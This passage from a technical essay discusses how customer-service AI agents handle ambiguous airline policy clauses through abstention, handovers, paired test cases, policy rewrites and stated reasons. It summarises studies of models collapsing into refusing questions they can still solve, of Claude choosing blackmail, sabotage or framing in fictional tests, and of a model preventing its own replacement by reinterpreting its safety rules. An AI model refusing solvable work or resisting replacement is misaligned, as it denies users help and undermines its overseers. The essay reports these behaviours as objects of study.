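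Results from other tasks are more encouraging. Abstain-R1's abstention rate rose from 30.0% to 40.1% and from 82.3% to 91.4% on two sets of unanswerable questions that it hadn't trained on. Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026), in *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, trained reward models to prefer an admission of ignorance when the legal passages supplied didn't contain the answer. Training mainly on criminal law from the Australian state of Victoria improved accuracy on questions about US housing statutes by 16.2 points. However, the law did settle these questions, and the researchers had removed the passage with the answer, whereas Martin's agent has the whole policy and the policy itself doesn't settle the gray-zone cases.

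Studies of working customer-service systems mostly treat handover as a routing problem. *Helping Customers in Distress* (2026) reports that over 90% of its agent's handovers were correct and that the agent made over 90% of the handovers it should have. The system in *Evidence-in-the-Loop* (2026) can use the model's signals to propose a handover, but a fixed program that tracks earlier clarifications and requests for a human decides whether to make it. Such a program can enforce a rule like "hand over after two failed clarifications", but it can't detect that a clause has two readings.

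The timing of a handover matters too. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026), a field experiment in Alibaba's customer service, found that human intervention did much less to restore service quality once customers had become frustrated. An airline that wants a human to decide Martin's case should therefore hand him over before the agent refuses him and he starts to argue.

None of this work trains an agent to hand over a case when the policy itself is open to dispute, so it is still a reasonable guess that such training would help with gray-zone cases.

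### Too many handovers

An agent may hand over clear cases to collect a safe reward. In Cao's runs, the three models succeeded in 51% of attempts at the 43 airline cases without a disputed clause. With a = 0.3 and c = 1, an agent with that success rate would average a reward of 0.02 per case by deciding everything and 0.30 by handing everything over. Even GPT-5, which succeeded in 64.5% of attempts, would average only 0.29 by deciding everything. An agent that can tell which cases it is likely to get right will do better by deciding those and handing over the rest, but early in training it may not be able to tell.

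*Abstention as an Action* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) proves that a model trained with the option to abstain can drift toward refusing everything if answering every question loses points on average and the same internal parameters control abstention across questions. Developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the original model, but its effect weakens along with the reward's as answers become rare. In an experiment, a model with 1.5 billion parameters stopped answering questions it could still solve within ten training steps. The average reward rises during such a collapse because the model stops losing points, so the collapse looks like progress to the developer.

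GRPO can also change the threshold for deciding a case. If one of eight attempts decides and the rest hand the case over, the decision has an advantage of 2.65 for a match or −2.65 for a miss, however large the penalty for a miss. Training then favors deciding whenever the chance of a match is above 50%, even if the developer intended a threshold of 65% or 86%.

Che and colleagues recommend that the model always answer during training and state its confidence. The operator sets a confidence threshold after training, and the agent hands over any case below it. In their experiments, this increased the number of questions answered and improved both accuracy and calibration. It suits customer service well, since an airline and a bookshop can set different thresholds for the same agent. But the confidence is only useful in gray-zone cases if the developer trained it on the spread of human answers.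 If it was trained on a single gold answer per case, it would measure how well the agent had learned the habits of the person who wrote those answers.

An agent can also learn a spurious rule about when to hedge. If every training conversation that calls the policy unclear begins with a complaint about a delay, the agent may come to hedge on all delay complaints, just as models learn to refuse harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones. It would then tell a silver member who complains about a delay and changes flights that the policy is unclear, even though the policy plainly allows the certificate. Liang and colleagues found that models can learn to admit ignorance without learning to explain it. When they skipped the initial supervised fine-tuning, the model admitted ignorance on 65.1% of unanswerable questions but correctly explained what was missing on only 8.5%. Operators should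 therefore ask the agent to name the clause and the point it leaves open, and check that the clause does leave that point open.

Every handover also takes a person's time, and needless ones add up because most cases are clear. If one request in a hundred were gray, an agent with the error rates of the Qwen version of CIGAsk would hand over about 27% of requests, and 97% of those handovers would be needless. With the Gemma version's error rates, it would hand over about 4%, and 79% of those handovers would be needless. Nobody has published the real share of gray requests.

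When little money is at stake, a handover may not be worth its cost, even in a gray case. With the even odds and costs assumed earlier for Muller's request ($50 for a wrong grant and $20 for a wrong refusal), refusing costs $10 on average, so a handover is worthwhile only if it costs less than $10. Otherwise, the agent can refuse and admit that the policy is unclear.

### Checking with paired cases

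An operator can tell whether an agent recognizes gaps in the policy or merely hedges on certain topics by giving it pairs of cases that differ only in whether the policy settles them. In Martin's case, the customer's words and the booking stay the same and only the policy changes. Under the original clause, the agent should hand the case over or admit uncertainty. If the policy adds that eligible customers may keep their booking and still receive a certificate, the agent should issue the certificate. If the policy instead states that customers who keep their booking get nothing, the agent should plainly refuse.

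The operator should count a pair as passed only if the agent handles both cases correctly. An agent that always or never hands cases over then scores zero. An agent that hands over a random share h of cases passes at most h(1 − h) of the pairs, which is never more than 25%.

Han and colleagues built 30 pairs in which changing one condition changes the right action, and 15 in which only the dialect changes and the right action should stay the same. But a simple classifier given only the customer's request chose the right action in 73.3% of the dialect cases. Pairs with identical requests and different policies rule out this shortcut, because an agent can pass them only by reading the policy.

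The test pairs should also concern different clauses from the training pairs. A developer could train on pairs about delay certificates and test on pairs about upgrades and cancellations. An agent that passes only on certificate pairs has learned when to be unsure about certificates, but will probably still state false rules about other clauses.

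## Repairing the policy and giving reasons

An operator can leave gray-zone cases out of training or teach the agent to hand them over, but neither approach changes the delay clause. The operator can also rewrite the clause. Adding one sentence about customers who keep their booking would settle the requests of Noah Muller and Ethan Martin, and those of every later customer in their position.

### Repairing the case or the clause

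Sierra's corrections of March 2026 changed the cases but not the policy's clauses. Cao finds three kinds of correction among the seven disputed cases. Muller, Martin and Mei Brown (the business-class customer with a delayed flight in Task 5) now want no change to their bookings, which is supposed to make the disputed wording irrelevant. In Task 13 and the family emergency case, the customer now rules out the workaround that the policy might allow. In Task 29 and Ivan Rossi's case, the workaround is now the expected answer.

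Repairing cases is quick and may be enough for a test, but each repair settles only one case. The next person who writes a case about a late flight will face the same clause and have to guess the maintainers' decision or infer it from old cases. An agent in training is worse off, since it sees neither the customer's private instructions nor the release notes.

Cao therefore outlines three additions to the policy, without testing them on an agent.

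| Clause | Proposed addition | Intended result |
|---|---|---|
| Delay compensation | Compensation requires that "the user has agreed to and the agent has completed" a change or cancellation. A customer who declines both gets nothing. | Muller and Martin get no certificate |
| Cabin upgrades | The agent must not suggest an upgrade as a way around a restriction on changes, except to a customer who explicitly asks for one | Rossi, who now asks for the upgrade, gets it and then the new flight. The customer with the emergency, who refuses to upgrade, gets neither. |
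| Rebooking | "Do not propose cancelling and rebooking as a workaround for a prohibited modification", with the same exception | The customer in Task 13, who wants only to change the existing booking, goes to a human. The customer in Task 29 gets a new booking. |

The compensation sentence settles Muller's and Martin's cases by adopting the strict reading. An airline that wanted to pay them could write the opposite sentence just as briefly. The new sentence also lets the agent suggest a change in order to issue the certificate. In one of Cao's runs, Kimi changed Brown's flights and then paid $200, the correct rate for four passengers. The gold answer is no compensation, but the new wording would allow the payment if Brown agreed to the change. The sentence also doesn't define "change", so a customer who adds a suitcase might qualify.

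The upgrade sentence fits both corrected cases, but it only governs what the agent may suggest. It doesn't settle whether an upgraded ticket still counts as basic economy. Kimi counted it as basic economy, and an agent that does the same could sell Rossi the upgrade and still refuse the new flight. Cao thinks the policy needs no rule on this point, but stating that an upgraded ticket follows the rules of its new cabin would be safer.

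The rebooking sentence is the weakest of the three. It requires an explicit request, yet Cao justifies the answer to Task 29 by saying that the agent may offer to rebook when the request implies it. The customer in that task wants to fly to New York's JFK airport instead of LaGuardia, which the policy doesn't allow as a modification. The customer in Task 13 also wants a different destination, Las Vegas instead of Los Angeles, so that request implies rebooking just as strongly. The two cases differ only in the refusal of a new booking. Rebooking also starts with a cancellation, and the sentence doesn't settle when a customer may cancel.

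A repaired clause can thus have its own gaps. An operator could put each new sentence through the four tests Cao used to find the original gaps.

### Why it matters where the rule is written

Suppose an airline wants to refuse compensation to everyone who keeps a delayed booking. The developer can write this rule into the policy or leave it only in the gold answers. If it is only in the gold answers, the agent's instructions permit either decision, and the agent earns its reward by learning to refuse people who keep their booking, which may be wrong at another company. If the rule is in the policy, the agent can earn the same reward by reading and applying it like any other clause.

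The agent also learns less from a repaired case, which is an advantage here. Most capable models follow a plain instruction without special training. If all eight attempts at Martin's case refuse him because the policy plainly requires it, GRPO has no difference between attempts to reinforce. Under the old clause, the attempts might have split evenly, which would have given the case the greatest possible weight.

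But the agent may still not read the repaired policy. If every training case comes with the same repaired text, the rules "refuse everyone who keeps a booking" and "follow the policy on these customers" earn the same reward. The developer can separate the two by varying the text. Suppose a share s of the late-flight cases comes with a policy of refusing these customers, and the rest come with a policy of paying them. An agent that always refuses earns an average reward of s, one that always pays earns 1 − s, and one that reads the policy and applies it correctly earns 1.

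| Share of cases with the refusing policy (s) | Always refuse | Always pay | Read the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

Reading the policy has no advantage over always refusing in the first row and the largest possible advantage in the last. Developers can easily write such variants for a fictional airline. Changing only the gold answers, as the March 2026 release did for Muller, can't create that advantage, because the agent's instructions stay the same.

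This argument is based on how rewards work, and nobody appears to have tested it by training one agent on repaired clauses and another on repaired cases. The closest result is from the experiments with Amazon's return policy. Agents followed the policy somewhat better once they had a fixed rule for each ambiguity, but they weren't trained on those rules.

### Borrowing from the law

When a legal rule is unclear, legislatures and government agencies can rewrite it, and judges can interpret it using established principles called canons of construction. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) adapts both approaches for language models. It starts from constitutional AI, a training method in which one model judges answers against a list of written principles and another model is trained on those judgments. If two judging models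 interpret a principle differently, the other model is trained on contradictory judgments.

The Princeton-led team took 56 principles from a published constitution for Anthropic's Claude models and turned each into a requirement, such as "Your response must minimize overall threats to humanity." Judge models then decided whether replies in real chatbot conversations met it. The researchers measured disagreement by entropy. If a share p of the judges finds that a reply complies, the entropy is

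−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

It is 0 when the judges are unanimous and 1 when they split evenly. With twelve judges, a single dissenter gives 0.41 and four dissenters give 0.92.

In the first experiment, five models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families acted as judges. For 20 of the 56 principles, at least one model dissented in more than half of the conversations. The researchers then tested twelve instructions, based on legal practice, for how to read a principle, such as narrowly or broadly. They gave all five models the same instruction each time, using 5,000 conversations and the five principles that divided the models most. Disagreement was at or near its highest when the models had no such instruction. Many of the instructions reduced disagreement over a requirement not to make unsupported assumptions about the user, but only a few did so for one about desiring solely humanity's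 benefit.

In the second experiment, a small Qwen model proposed new wordings for the principles themselves, and a larger one judged conversations under each wording twelve times, once for each way of reading. One version of the method generated ten candidates per round, kept the one that produced the least disagreement, and stopped when the improvement became negligible. Another used GRPO to train the small model, with a reward for agreement and a penalty that grew as the new text moved further from the old. The table shows the best results on 5,000 new conversations, with the principles shortened.

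| Original: a response must … | Revised: a response must … | Average entropy |
|---|---|---|
| discourage and oppose torture, slavery and cruelty | not promote or condone them | 0.265 → 0.027 |
| respect everyone's privacy, property and other rights | not infringe them | 0.345 → 0.096 |
| respect freedom of thought, expression and religion | contain nothing that violates them | 0.317 → 0.051 |
| minimize overall threats to humanity | prioritize actions that reduce global risks and harm | 0.413 → 0.033 |
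| minimize long-term risks for humanity | prioritize actions that reduce those risks | 0.337 → 0.016 |

Seven people compared the old and new texts, and the researchers selected revisions that most of them thought substantially preserved the meaning. But the first three revisions turn a duty into a prohibition. For example, a cake recipe would violate a duty to oppose torture but not a prohibition on condoning it. Judges probably agree more about the new wording partly because it requires less.

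The same problem would arise with the delay clause. A sentence that refuses Martin and a sentence that pays him would both bring disagreement close to zero, so entropy can't show which one the airline wants. He et al. acknowledge that consistent judgments may not match the rule-maker's intent. They also made an ad hoc choice of the twelve ways of reading and relied on a single judge model for the rewriting. Their work applies broad moral principles to general chat, which is very different from deciding baggage fees.

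An operator could still borrow the canons directly by writing a default into its policy. It could state, for example, that the agent may grant only benefits the text expressly provides, or that it should hand over any request the text doesn't cover. One such sentence would settle many gaps. The first default would make the agent deny requests, as it might otherwise learn to do from arbitrary answers, but a bookshop can see the default in the text and reverse it. A default for requests the text doesn't cover would not settle Martin's case on its own, because the clause does mention late flights. The policy would also have to state whether the agent should read conditions strictly.

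### Finding the clauses that need repair

Disagreement between models can point to faults in a policy's text. Zhang and colleagues stress-tested OpenAI's specification, the document that sets out how its models should behave. They scored answers from 0 to 6 by how strongly each favored a particular value, and measured disagreement by the spread of the scores. A majority of three judge models found fault with all five answers in 0.7% of the requests on which OpenAI's five models disagreed least, and in 9.7% of those on which they disagreed most.

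One contradiction behind such results is between the principle that models should assume users have good intentions and the safety rules against giving out risky information. A researcher's question can fall under both. Another principle, which requires an "objective point of view", is too vague to settle how models should advise a company on charging different prices in richer and poorer regions.

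The 9.7% figure depends heavily on the judges. If one judge's objection was enough to fault an answer, all five answers were at fault in 49.4% of the most disputed requests. The judges also read the specification differently. When a user asked for a great-grandmother's account of surviving the Holocaust to be rewritten in modern slang and a model declined, Gemini 2.5 Pro approved of the refusal, citing a passage that lets the assistant push back like a conscientious employee. Claude 4 Sonnet objected to the refusal because the specification lets users have their own texts transformed. The requests were also designed to set values against each other, so neither percentage measures how often ordinary requests run into a gap.

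Models can also agree when the specification is flawed. All five OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good. Zhang and colleagues consider this refusal contrary to the specification's instructions to present any point of view, though the specification also requires factual accuracy.

Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning* that disagreement between models is an unreliable sign of contradictions in a specification. Models may disagree because of their training rather than the text, and a contradiction causes no disagreement if every model resolves it the same way. The paper's method, VeriSpec, examines the specification directly. Xie and colleagues divided OpenAI's text into 405 rules and sorted related ones into 32 groups, because checking every pair would have meant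 more than 80,000 comparisons. A language model then searched each group for contradictions. It could report one only by describing a concrete situation in which two rules applied, no answer satisfied both, and nothing else in the text resolved the conflict.

It reported 13 contradictions, and the researchers confirmed five. In one, a user asks the assistant to add comments to code that contains a syntax error and to reply with only code. One rule requires the assistant to leave everything else unchanged, and another requires it to produce code that runs. OpenAI's developers responded positively and began discussing the findings internally. The check cost $11.12 per confirmed contradiction, so an operator could afford a similar one, but someone would have to weed out the false alarms, which made up most of the reports.

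VeriSpec would probably miss the delay clause because it contradicts nothing. Cao's other gaps are also mostly omissions and undefined terms. But asking for a concrete situation would also help with these gaps. A reviewer could ask a model to describe a customer who would be treated differently under two readings of a clause, then ask the operator which outcome it wants.

### Attaching reasons to answers

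A repaired clause covers the customers its author thought of, and explaining the reason for the clause may help the agent with the others. If the airline explains that the certificate makes up for the trouble of rearranging a trip, the agent can infer that a customer who only adds a suitcase doesn't qualify. If the airline describes the certificate as an apology for the wait, Martin has a good claim to one.

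*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the best evidence that reasons matter in training. The researchers, at Anthropic, placed Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional situations where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime to reach a goal. It did so 22% of the time. They then fine-tuned it on about 10,000 conversations in which the assistant declined to misbehave in similar situations. This reduced the rate only to 15%.

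They next generated conversations with extra instructions, such as to consider the role of AI carefully and be open about uncertainty, and removed those instructions before training. The assistant again declined to misbehave in every conversation, but it was now more likely to discuss its ethics and values. With the best set of instructions, the rate fell to about 3%. The assistant's decisions were the same in both sets of conversations, so a developer who compared only outcomes could not have told the sets apart. But the extra instructions also asked for honesty and deference to humans, so the explanations may not account for the whole difference.

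The researchers got similar results from conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and asks for advice. Training on 3 million tokens of these conversations worked as well as training on about 28 times as much of the earlier kind of data, although the assistant in them never had to make the decision itself. The most important step in producing the conversations was having Claude revise each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution. Without this revision, the misconduct rate was 19% instead of about 1%. All these explanations appeared in the visible answer, as a customer-service agent's would, and not in the model's hidden reasoning.

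Li and colleagues' experiment with cheese preferences showed that a stated reason can steer what a model learns from identical answers. Reasons can also go into the rules themselves, and the same researchers compared three specifications built on the same five rules. The first stated only the rules, the second explained the values behind them, and the third divided them into many subrules and was as long as the second. The researchers trained two Qwen models with 32 billion parameters on documents about each specification and then on conversations that followed it, using equal amounts of text. In the test, the model runs a company's email, discovers that it may be replaced and has a chance to prevent this by harmful means.

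Explanations and subrules both reduced misconduct compared with the bare rules. They also reduced what Li and colleagues call policy misuse, in which a model reinterprets its own safety rules to justify a harmful act.

| Specification | Policy misuse, Qwen2.5 | Policy misuse, Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|
| Rules only | 20% | 6% |
| Rules and subrules | 12% | 2% |
| Rules and explanations | 2% | 0% |

An airline can use both subrules and explanations. Subrules are easier to check, and one that says adding baggage doesn't count as a change leaves little to argue about. Explanations cover situations that nobody listed, but customers can use them to argue for more. For example, a passenger who hears that the certificate is an apology may demand one for a ten-minute delay.

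These numbers don't show how giving reasons would affect training on refund cases. The tests concern severe misconduct, where the right action is not in dispute. A model has also read a great deal about why blackmail is wrong before anyone trains it to be an assistant, and an explanation can build on that. It has probably read nothing about why a particular airline pays $50 for a late flight. The earlier finding, that models refuse fewer harmless requests when the refusals they are trained on give specific reasons, is somewhat closer to customer service, but it also comes from safety training.

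Reasons can do harm if the case writer makes them up. A writer who doesn't know why the airline limited its certificates could invent a plausible explanation, such as that customers who keep their flight have suffered no real loss. The agent might then apply this idea to late parcels and broken lamps, so the arbitrary answer would affect more cases than it would have without the explanation. It is safer for the explanation to cite the policy ("this airline requires a change of booking first") and, where the policy doesn't settle the case, to say so.

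### Gaps that remain

No operator will fix every problem in a policy, and each new clause can interact with the old ones. A policy with 40 clauses has 780 pairs that might conflict or combine in unexpected ways, and adding one clause creates 40 more pairs.

Some gaps in a policy are deliberate. He and colleagues note that lawmakers may leave wording open to help them agree on a text or to let the rule adapt to new circumstances. An airline might want the same freedom to make exceptions for good customers. It can still reduce the harm by writing down who decides, such as a supervisor, without fixing the decision in advance.

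Repairing policies therefore creates a problem if developers train agents only on the repaired versions. Every training case would have an answer in the policy, so training would never reward the agent for admitting that a policy is unclear or penalize it for presenting its first reading as the rule. At a company whose policy still has gaps, the agent might refuse customers like Martin with complete confidence, even though no arbitrary answer had taught it to.

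To prevent this, a developer can keep the old wording after repairing a clause and train the agent on Martin's request under all three versions of the policy: one that rules the request out, one that allows it, and the original, which leaves it undecided. If the three appear equally often, an agent that always refuses, always pays or always hands the request over is right a third of the time. Someone still has to confirm that the original wording leaves the request undecided, but a record of why the operator changed it is better evidence than one reviewer's impression.

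Handovers can also guide repairs. If agents name the clause and what it leaves out whenever they pass a case to a human, the operator can count how often customers run into each gap and rewrite the most affected clauses first.
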